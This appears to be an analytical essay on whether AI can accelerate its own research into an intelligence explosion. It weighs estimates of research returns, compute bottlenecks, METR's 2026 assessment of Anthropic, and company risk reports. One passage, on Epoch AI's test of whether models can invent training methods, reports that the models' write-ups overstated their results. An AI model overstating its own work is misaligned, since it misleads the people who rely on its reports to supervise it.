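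*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario AI 2027, rejects both slow diffusion and strict speed limits. One reply to the weak-links argument is that AI may learn to do the bottleneck tasks too. The machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert argues in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* that AI research will resist automation because it depends on hunches and on poking around in data. A reader replies in the comments that an AI able to beat people at AI research as a whole could, by definition, do the messy parts too. That is right, but it leaves open how long such an AI would take to build.

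Narayanan and Kapoor think people will keep deciding and delivering even where AI is able to, for two reasons. Once AI can make a certain kind of decision, every competitor can use it, so human judgement moves to harder decisions. Laws and shared norms can also require that a person remain accountable. This second reason makes their forecast partly a recommendation, since a company or country that dropped the requirement might move much faster, at greater risk.

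Adoption is also much faster inside AI companies than outside them, because their staff build the tools, understand them and need no regulator's permission to use them on their own research. An intelligence explosion could start there while hospitals were still choosing an AI supplier, unless something such as a chip shortage held it back. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that limits outside the laboratory would remain. New medical treatments, for example, often need 10 to 15 years of clinical trials. This reply is much stronger for medicine than for hacking, which needs nobody's approval. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in their 2025 guide that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, and Narayanan's 2026 defence of it applies only "unless and until" there is such a discontinuity.

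### What would count against this view

The view is hard to refute with news about AI models. Narayanan and Kapoor say that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of it, because it concerns what happens after invention. But they have made two predictions that could be proved wrong. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially in teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, and that it will be no better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. If AI clearly outperformed trained people at either task, that would cast doubt on the claim that people are already near the limits of performance.

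Other observations would undermine other parts of the case. If software releases began to rise almost as fast as lines of code, AI would be deciding what to build and delivering it as well as writing the code. Companies might replace whole departments with AI without reorganising first, whereas factories had to reorganise to benefit from electricity. An AI trained without new data from the workplace might prove as good at running a business as at proving theorems, contrary to Reed's argument. Several years of economic growth far above 2 per cent, spread well beyond the technology industry, would directly refute the prediction of slow change. The most demanding test would come if an AI company fully automated its research. If hospitals, courts and building sites still worked much as before a few years later, Narayanan and Kapoor would have been right about the point they are least confident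 about.

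## Whether AI software can keep improving itself without more chips

The standard model predicts a software intelligence explosion if r, the returns to research effort, is above 1 once AI does all the research. Nobody has observed AI progress with a fixed number of chips, because the leading companies buy more every year. Estimates of r therefore come from a period when the numbers of chips and researchers both grew rapidly, and much of the dispute is about how much each contributed to progress.

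### Estimating r from past progress

When software efficiency grows at a steady rate, research effort must be growing just fast enough to make up for improvements getting harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues show that r then equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort, with both rates in logarithms. If efficiency triples every year while effort doubles, r is log 3 / log 2, or about 1.6. If effort also triples, r is 1.

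In 2025 Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and language models, measuring research effort by the number of people who had published papers in each field. Chan and colleagues, who rely on these estimates, give central values of 1.2 to 1.9, which would mean acceleration in all three fields. However, the uncertainty is large. Only the 90 per cent interval for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, lies wholly above 1. The intervals for the other two fields are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71.

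Counting authors is a crude way to measure research effort, because fields borrow from one another. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, uses an important component from computer vision. Borrowing would not matter if the number of researchers had grown equally fast in every field. If the uncounted fields grew more slowly, total effort grew more slowly than the author count, and the true r is higher than estimated.

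Software efficiency is even harder to measure. These estimates of r assume that it improves about threefold a year, so that each year developers need a third as much compute as the year before to train an equally capable model. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter article from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent interval from twofold to fiftyfold. The higher figure covers all of training, including the later stages that turn a raw language model into a reasoning system. According to the article, this correction should raise r several-fold. By the formula above, however, it would roughly double r, to between 2.5 and 4.0, and only if efficiency was already growing tenfold a year in the period the estimates cover. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a narrower measure, the time it takes to train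 a model to GPT-2's level, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or only about 2.5-fold a year.

Even a good historical estimate might not apply to an intelligence explosion. Economists have tested the standard model on inputs that grow by a few per cent a year, but automation could multiply research labour thousands of times. The model implies that infinitely many researchers would make infinite progress instantly, while real researchers often need the result of one experiment before they can design the next. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that such limits could delay an explosion.

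Today's AI agents also seem to run out of research ideas sooner than people do. Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment by the evaluation organisation METR in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Each 1 per cent of speed-up costs about $2,500 in human labour. The agents found their first improvements cheaply but almost stopped making progress after spending a few thousand dollars. The result comes from a single run, and better models may get further, but it suggests that a million copies of a current model would contribute much less than a million human researchers.

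### Whether more researchers can make up for fewer experiments

An AI researcher with a new idea usually needs chips to test it. If AI companies had far more researchers but no more chips, they could plan each experiment more carefully, but they could not run many more. Economists measure how well one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). Chips and research labour are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. If the two inputs carry equal weight, a common formula for research effort is

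F = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

K is the compute for experiments and L is research labour. With K fixed, the formula gives the following increases in research effort.

| σ | 100 times as much labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 times the effort | 2 times the effort |
| 0.83 | 6.0 | 32 |
| 0.9 | 7.5 | 512 |
| 1 | 10 | No limit |
| 2 | 30 | No limit |

Complements therefore impose a ceiling, but it can be very high. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* includes an example like the second row, in which unlimited AI labour makes software progress about 30 times as fast. At that speed, years of progress could fit into a month or two before harder problems slowed it down. At a σ of 0.5, automating research could at most double the research effort.

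Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what unlimited growth would require in each case. If σ is above 1, r only has to be above 1. If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's share of research spending has to be above 1. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. Multiplying by a third reduces Ho and Whitfill's range for r from 1.2 to 1.9 down to between 0.4 and 0.6, so software progress would slow down. Ho and Whitfill made a similar adjustment, and all their estimates fell below 1. If σ is below 1, unlimited growth is possible only if improvements become so much easier to find that a constant number of human researchers could have caused an explosion on their own. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible.

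To estimate σ, they collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Each of the 27 observations covers one company in one year and includes staff numbers, pay, the price of compute and the amount of compute used. The method relies on how companies respond to prices. If companies buy much more compute per employee when it becomes cheap relative to staff, that suggests they can use one in place of the other.

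Whitfill and Wu analysed the data in two ways and got opposite answers. When they used compute as the input, σ was 2.58, so chips would not block an explosion. Replacing compute with the number of experiments a company could run at nearly the scale of its largest models gave a σ of −0.10. A negative σ makes no economic sense, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would add nothing without extra experiments.

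The answers differ because a unit of compute became much cheaper relative to staff pay, while a near-full-size experiment became more expensive. Companies spent a growing share of their budgets on compute as its unit price fell, which is what they would do if it could replace staff. But their largest models grew so quickly that the price of a near-full-size experiment rose faster than pay. Companies kept shifting money towards experiments even so, as they would if hiring more staff could not make up for running fewer experiments.

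To choose between these results, we need to know how much small experiments reveal about large models. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, as Chan and colleagues point out, and automated researchers might get better at it. But Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". More efficient software would not solve this problem by itself. It would reduce the compute needed for experiments, but it would also make the largest models more capable for the same compute, so a company that wanted to test ideas at full scale could still run only a few tests.

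The data are too poor to settle the question. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research and development compute that year for experiments and only 10 per cent for final training runs. That would make research compute nine times training compute, not a third of it. An error of this kind would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant. If the ratio changed, the second estimate of σ could be badly wrong, as Whitfill and Wu acknowledge, because their assumption makes the number of full-scale experiments the same in every year. Neither estimate deserves much weight, but the conditions Whitfill and Wu derived show why σ matters so much.

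### Improvements that depended on bigger training runs

Chips could also limit progress through training itself. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) started from an earlier estimate that algorithms made training language models 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They tried to identify the inventions responsible by removing them one at a time from a small transformer and measuring how much more compute it then needed.

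Most of the inventions had little effect. Together, those tested increased training efficiency less than 10-fold, and published estimates for other inventions add less than another factor of 10. That leaves most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained. Gundlach and colleagues also compared transformers with the older LSTM networks they replaced, at several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

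Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to the largest models of 2023 and could account for a 3,360-fold gain. The switch to transformers contributed a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data contributed a factor of 3.7. Everything else they examined contributed a combined factor of only about 2.6. So two ideas, both worth more in larger training runs, may explain most of the progress that seemed to come from a steady stream of inventions.

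If that is right, the historical estimates of r count gains that came from chips as the result of research. Cunningham and colleagues report that Gundlach's team puts algorithmic progress at about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold a year for small ones. With research effort tripling every year, those rates imply an r of about 0.8 for the largest models and 0.4 for small ones. In an extreme case, better algorithms would help only as long as there was enough compute to exploit them, so a company with a fixed number of chips would eventually stop making progress however many AI researchers it had.

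Cunningham and colleagues give a good reply in an appendix. Researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected to have more chips every year, and so had little reason to look for methods that make the most of a fixed supply. If the supply stopped growing, or a company told its AI to improve itself on the chips it had, the search could shift to those methods. University laboratories, which have far fewer chips than companies, already do some research of this kind. So past dependence on scale need not continue, but this is not evidence that equally large improvements are possible at a fixed scale. Anson Ho, who wrote the Epoch AI article, suspects that such improvements are hard to find, since otherwise someone would probably have found them.

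The experiments also cover only part of software progress. Gundlach and colleagues did not test improvements in data or in the later stages of training. They trained small models, and Epoch AI notes that their conclusions about the largest models extrapolate across five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI thinks much of the progress may have come from better data, such as carefully filtered text and examples written by other models. In one early case, a small model trained to imitate a larger one kept 97 per cent of the larger model's abilities with 3 per cent of the compute. Imitation alone cannot advance the frontier, because someone has to train the larger model first. But AI could also design new practice problems and check the answers, which might depend much less on larger training runs.

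The newest evidence supports the same conclusion. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent growth in model capabilities. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. Kaplan adds that public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high. Researchers usually calculate software progress as the part of a capability gain that compute does not explain. If they have overestimated compute more for recent models than for older ones, they have underestimated both software progress and r.

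Kaplan's statement makes a shortage of compute for training look less serious. It is much weaker evidence about whether a shortage would limit experiments, because a modest final training run can follow thousands of tests that use a lot of compute. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

### When hardware research speeds up too

An explosion is hardest to achieve when the number of chips is fixed. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) studies an economy in which AI automates research on software and part of the work in other sectors. Advances in one kind of research help the others, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

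In Cunningham and colleagues' version of the condition, the strengths of the loops must add up to more than 1 for progress to accelerate. A software loop with a strength of 0.7 would die out alone. If AI's revenues paid for enough chips and data to add 0.4, the total would be 1.1 and progress would accelerate.

In a simple simulation based on trends in AI, Davidson and his co-authors found that fully automating software research and automating 5 per cent of the work elsewhere led to a singularity, meaning growth to infinity in finite time, within six years. Ord's argument about generation times makes such growth unrealistic. The more useful finding is that a little automation outside software can make a large difference. In their model, tasks that AI cannot yet do did not prevent the explosion, provided AI learned to do them fast enough. Chan and colleagues caution that there are no data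 on which research tasks will stay hard to automate or how much those tasks would slow the rest. So evidence that chips limit the software loop would count strongly against an explosion within months, but only weakly against one that takes several years and includes new chips.

### How much a better model has to help

The calculations so far mostly assume that AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is already strong enough today, with people still doing much of the work. Progress accelerates by itself if the product of three numbers is above 1:

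- the return to research, r
- the percentage by which research effort rises when AI becomes 1 per cent more capable
- the percentage by which AI's capability rises when its software becomes 1 per cent more efficient.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) by Anson Ho and colleagues. Individual tests soon become too easy to distinguish the best models. The index combines many tests by estimating each test's difficulty and each model's ability on a single scale, so it can compare models that never took the same test. Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so one point equals a little under four weeks of progress at the frontier.

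In past data, developers needed about 15 per cent more compute to gain one point. Cunningham and colleagues assume that more efficient software has the same effect as more compute, so a point also takes about 15 per cent more efficiency. They set r at 1 because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. Each new point therefore has to raise research effort by at least 15 per cent for the next point to come as quickly. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to raise the company's research effort by that much.

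Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual figure at 9 per cent. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers faster at all. In a more recent survey, Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread evenly over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, so the researchers conclude that acceleration was not yet self-sustaining over this period.

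The conclusion depends heavily on r, because the required gain is about 15.4 per cent divided by r. Ho and Whitfill's estimates of r lower the required gain considerably.

| r | Gain in research effort needed per ECI point | Total gain needed over 16 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 12-fold |
| 1.2 | 13% | 8-fold |
| 1.9 | 8% | 3.7-fold |

At 1.9, the fourfold gain would be just enough. Combining the two studies is rough, because Ho and Whitfill count only researchers as effort, while Cunningham and colleagues also count the chips that researchers use. But the table shows that different estimates of r within the published range can give opposite answers.

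The fourfold figure is probably much too high, though. It is the engineers' own estimate, which Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely an overestimate. They cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. The calculation also pairs a survey about Claude Mythos Preview with the test score of a different model.

A larger problem is that engineers' productivity is only one part of research effort. If labour makes up a third of research spending and σ is 1, making every researcher four times as productive raises total effort by only about 60 per cent, because the number of experiments stays the same. Spread over 16 points, that is about 3 per cent a point, well below every threshold in the table. The essay *My picture of the present in AI* similarly estimates that AI makes engineering 1.6 times as fast but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast,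 since engineering is only part of the labour, labour is only one input to better algorithms, and algorithms are only one source of progress.

An average over 16 points can hide a recent increase. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, each would have been worth 17 per cent, which is above the highest threshold. With the more realistic gain of 60 per cent, each would have been worth about 6 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running AI coding agents had risen a hundredfold in six months, which suggests the company found them much more useful than before.

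The software loop therefore probably could not sustain itself in the period the calculation covers, but it is uncertain how long that will remain true. METR's later *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), summarises the assessment as finding no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. But AI companies were still adding chips, so a chip shortage might not yet have had much effect.

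### Experiments and data that would settle the question

The most direct test would be to randomly give research teams different amounts of labour and compute, then compare their progress. If teams with twice as many researchers did nearly as well as teams with twice as much of both, chips would not be much of a bottleneck. Such a trial would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest cheaper options, such as varying the amount of AI labour instead, or asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute or both. Their guesses would be weak evidence about the effect of a thousandfold increase in labour, but managers know more than outsiders about what is holding their teams back today.

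Another trial could measure how much research effort rises with capability. A company could give some teams its newest model and others a model that scores five points lower. If r is 1, the teams with the newer model would do about 2.2 times as much research, counting everything from ideas to finished experiments. A gain of only 20 or 30 per cent would be strong evidence that the loop was still too weak to sustain itself. The company would need to repeat the trial with each generation of models, because the effect seems to be growing.

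Larger versions of Gundlach and colleagues' experiments would show whether software improvements depend on scale. Researchers could test the same algorithms on small and large models, then hold the algorithms fixed and vary the data. They could also ask a well-staffed team to make as much progress as possible without increasing its training compute. That would test the claim that researchers have neglected such improvements because they never needed them. Only a few companies have enough chips to run these tests at the scale of today's best models.

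Companies could also improve estimates of r without running any experiments, by publishing how much compute went into each model released since 2024 and how their research spending divides between staff, experiments and running AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on the last of these. Tadepalli suggests measuring separately how fast AI becomes more efficient and how fast it takes over new research tasks, since an explosion might require both.

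Anthropic and OpenAI have started to publish some of this information. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes figures on how much of the company's research AI performs and how the company allocates its compute. In November and December 2026, both companies also published how their models' "loss" has changed over time. Loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, and a lower value is better. Kaplan points out that it leaves out the reinforcement learning that follows, in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. Outsiders also can't tell how much of the improvement came from better software rather than more chips without knowing how much compute it took to reach each loss value.

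## How much AI is speeding up AI research so far

The best direct evidence comes from METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic. METR concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Anthropic removed most of the evidence for this from the published version. Figures from Google DeepMind and controlled tests are lower.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

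METR had a small team inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. The data covered unreleased models, but METR did not have unrestricted access to those models or to Anthropic's systems (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its AI. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

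METR estimated that, on tasks with clear goals and answers, Anthropic's models had recently been improving about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

The main published evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called AECI. METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the same scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

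The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR offered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise and mean that part of the doubling wasn't real. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests, in which case Anthropic's own trend would be the better guide.

Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone could fit a single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, with otherwise unchanged progress. Adding the unreleased internal models makes that explanation hard to defend and raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. But a jump may still be part of the explanation. In *dprkay's Shortform*, an informal post on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph with a jump at Mythos followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before, and found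 that this fitted quite well. There are too few models to clearly distinguish faster progress alone from a jump followed by faster progress.

METR guessed AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought factors other than AI had probably contributed to the faster progress of late 2025. If the pace of progress doubled and AI accounted for 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone made progress 1.8 times as fast. If the pace rose to 1.3 times its earlier level, which is METR's lower figure, AI alone made progress about 1.24 times as fast.

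### The missing evidence

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, but METR could say when Anthropic had done so and whether METR's conclusions depended on what was missing. The conclusions did depend on it, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it removed this evidence to avoid helping other developers move faster.

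Readers therefore have to take much of the assessment on trust, especially the 80 per cent figure. One reason to trust it is that, according to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. Researchers who change their minds after seeing confidential data have probably seen something more persuasive than the published graph. But METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it.

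Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities before METR had reached any conclusion about it. METR acknowledged that criticising a company's redactions could affect METR's future access. These limits matter because, as Chan and Huamani (2026) observe in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, the public still gets most of its information about AI development from the companies. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, which gave it a reason to make its progress look fast. Its chief executive had also just called for slower progress across the industry.

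Even with complete publication, the tests would be an increasingly poor measure of how much Anthropic's models have improved, because the models already score near the maximum on many of them. METR's tests of public models show a similar difficulty. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that abilities useful for AI research are rising quickly and becoming harder to measure.

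### What Anthropic and Google DeepMind have reported

In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report saying that AI had sped up its research substantially, though by less than a factor of two. A confidential version of the report was less certain, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said that an overall speedup above two seemed plausible. From one of the private indicators, METR calculated a speedup of 1.97, which is closer to two than the public wording suggests.

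A factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for when AI has dramatically accelerated AI progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the threshold's two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the increase must plausibly come from AI doing research rather than from more compute or other inputs. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

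Anthropic first told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, basing this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the confidential evidence, thinks the observed acceleration was already enough. Anthropic could accept METR's estimate and still disagree with Cotra, since the estimate covers well-specified tasks and the policy concerns overall capabilities. The uncertainty range is 1.3 to 3, so no one can say confidently whether the company is above or below two.

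Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress when it published its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* in October 2026, according to Decrypt's article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes, and the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind credited to more compute and organisational investment. FutureSearch (2026) notes that the model's documentation lists both of the company's thresholds for automating and accelerating AI research as not reached.

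The following month, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). His remark does not necessarily contradict the October report. If ideas are getting harder to find, progress might have slowed without AI's help, so AI can be important to research even while progress continues at its usual pace. A remark in an interview is also weaker evidence than a measured trend. Together, the two companies' figures suggest that AI may have changed the pace of progress at Anthropic before it did at Google DeepMind, which would also fit METR's lower estimate for all developers.

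### Whole research projects

METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". Two controlled tests support METR's finding.

In October 2026 Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had never seen (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The models could use thousands of dollars' worth of computing time for experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's improvement, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. The models' write-ups overstated their results, which is a problem for any company that wants AI to do research with less supervision.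 Two newer models did better but still fell short of the human method, even though it was not new to them.

A single target is a narrow test of invention, because a model might fail to match this method but find a better idea in another area. Researchers also choose successful published methods as targets, and most human researchers would probably fail to invent a comparable method in a few days. The result is good evidence that these models could not reliably replace the best human work, but weaker evidence about how they compare with an average researcher.

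Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested AI agents on whole research questions instead. They gave the agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of compute. The agents completed all the engineering without human help, but the researchers who wrote the two papers rejected both results. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a post about the study, the team explains that most tests of AI research use narrow tasks with easily verified results, while real research can be much messier.

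Two questions is a very small sample. The original authors also knew their own answers and might have undervalued a different approach, though they understood the problems better than almost any other reviewer could. The most useful finding is that the agents finished the engineering but lacked research judgement. This suggests that AI could speed up a human team a great deal without being able to replace it.

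Newer models have not clearly closed this gap. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the models, including the two that lead Epoch AI's capabilities index, met the standard it expects of its employees. This is consistent with METR's doubling, because a team can benefit from an assistant even if it has to check the assistant's work.

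### Code and staff surveys

Companies often cite how much code their AI writes. Anthropic said in its August report that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code the company added to its products and internal systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Such figures show that people use the tools, but the same amount of code can represent very different amounts of research. Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up during a period when its AI wrote most of its code.

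In July 2026 Thomas Kwa of METR tried to work out what an eightfold increase in Anthropic's code output implied for researchers' productivity. Suppose coding originally took half of their time. Using a simple economic model in which extra code can partly replace other work, Kwa calculated that each researcher becomes 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times as productive. If every piece of research instead needed fixed amounts of code and other work, productivity and the amount of useful code could at most double, so most of the extra code would be wasted.

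Kwa concluded that coding agents alone had made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive, assuming that the new code is as concise and as good as code written before 2025. Others at METR disagree. In the GitHub study, eight times as much code brought only 30 per cent more releases, which is a good reason for caution. Easier coding can also lead people to test ideas that were not worth testing before, so the number of experiments may rise much faster than the number of useful results.

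Asking researchers how much AI helps them avoids counting code, but their answers may be wrong. In 2025 METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source programmers working on projects they knew well, and randomly allowed or forbade AI on each of 246 tasks. Tasks took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed, yet the programmers believed afterwards that it had made them about 20 per cent faster. We can learn almost nothing about today's models from the trial, but it shows that people can misjudge even whether AI is helping them.

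A later METR study found that programmers worked 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast with AI, according to AI Futures. METR thought these figures were too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to join a study that might require them to work without it. This problem gets worse as the tools improve, since the people who would show the largest gains become the hardest to recruit.

In METR's May 2026 survey, technical workers said AI made them about three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable to their teams or managers. People may use AI for extra tasks that it does quickly but that matter little. That month METR also reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk. METR criticised the survey's small sample, wording and coarse answer choices, and noted that Anthropic had counted a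 missing answer as a negative one. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research similarly asks what question staff had answered and how long they had spent on it.

Some Anthropic staff now report a roughly twelvefold gain from internal models, according to Cotra. Given this history, the number deserves little weight by itself. It would be more informative if researchers first predicted how long a project would take with an older model, then did similar projects with either that model or an internal one, assigned at random.

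### How much faster researchers would have to be

One can also estimate the speedup in software progress by working backwards from METR's doubling. Overall progress comes from both software and training compute. If software normally accounts for half of progress and compute keeps growing at its usual rate, software has to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. If software accounts for two-thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty about how much of the acceleration is due to AI.

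Researchers have to speed up by more than software progress does, because they also depend on chips for experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and experimental compute matter equally, so labour has to rise by the square of the increase in software progress. Making software progress two to three times faster would then take four to nine times as much labour. Faster research also uses up easy improvements sooner, so Cotra guesses that labour would by now have to rise about tenfold. This means researchers working as if they had ten days for every day that passes, which is more demanding than having ten times as many colleagues.

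Cotra notes that tenfold is close to the twelvefold gain that staff report. But the calculation assumes that AI caused most of the doubling, so it can't be used as evidence that AI did. The result also depends heavily on the weight given to labour. If that weight were one-third, in line with labour's estimated share of research costs, labour would have to increase by the cube of the increase in software progress, or 8 to 27 times. An AI that cannot complete a research project on its own seems unlikely to have made researchers 27 times as productive. Either labour matters more than its share of costs suggests, or AI contributed less to the acceleration than METR thinks.

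If METR's central estimate is right, it rules out some strong claims about chip shortages. If labour and compute have equal weights and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, even unlimited labour could only double research effort, which is too little to make software progress two and a half or three times as fast. But if overall progress was only 1.3 times as fast, it was still within that limit. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, regards the finding as evidence against severe bottlenecks but says that compute could still become a constraint as research labour grows.

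### A growing loop or a one-time gain

Davidson divides the software loop into three steps. More capable AI supplies more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. He thinks METR's findings strongly support the first step but add only a little support for the second. They support the third somewhat, because some recent progress seems to have come from methods that happened to work unusually well. He moderately raised his estimate of the chance of an intelligence explosion.

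A doubling of pace could come from a loop that had just begun to sustain itself or from a one-time gain. A one-time gain could occur if coding agents took over most of the programming and left people with work that is much harder to speed up. A new training method could also raise the pace until researchers had used up its easy applications. In a recent case, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which did not require a loop.

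Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated that each point on the capabilities index had been adding about 9 per cent to research effort, less than the 15 per cent needed for self-sustaining acceleration. METR's findings suggest the contribution is now larger, but do not show that it exceeds 15 per cent.

The next year should provide better evidence. AECI has recently been rising by about 29 points a year, which implies roughly 15 a year before the acceleration. The table shows what would happen if the pace immediately returned to its old level, stayed where it is, or doubled again smoothly over a year.

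| Pace after October 2026 | Points gained in six months | Points gained in a year | Pace at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns to the old level | 8 | 15 | 15 a year |
| Stays at the recent level | 15 | 29 | 29 a year |
| Doubles again | 17 | 42 | 58 a year |

After six months, a steady pace would be hard to distinguish from one that was doubling, because the difference would be about three points and dprkay infers from METR's graph that versions of the same model can differ by 1.6 to 1.7. After a year, the difference would be 13 points, large enough to show in several models.

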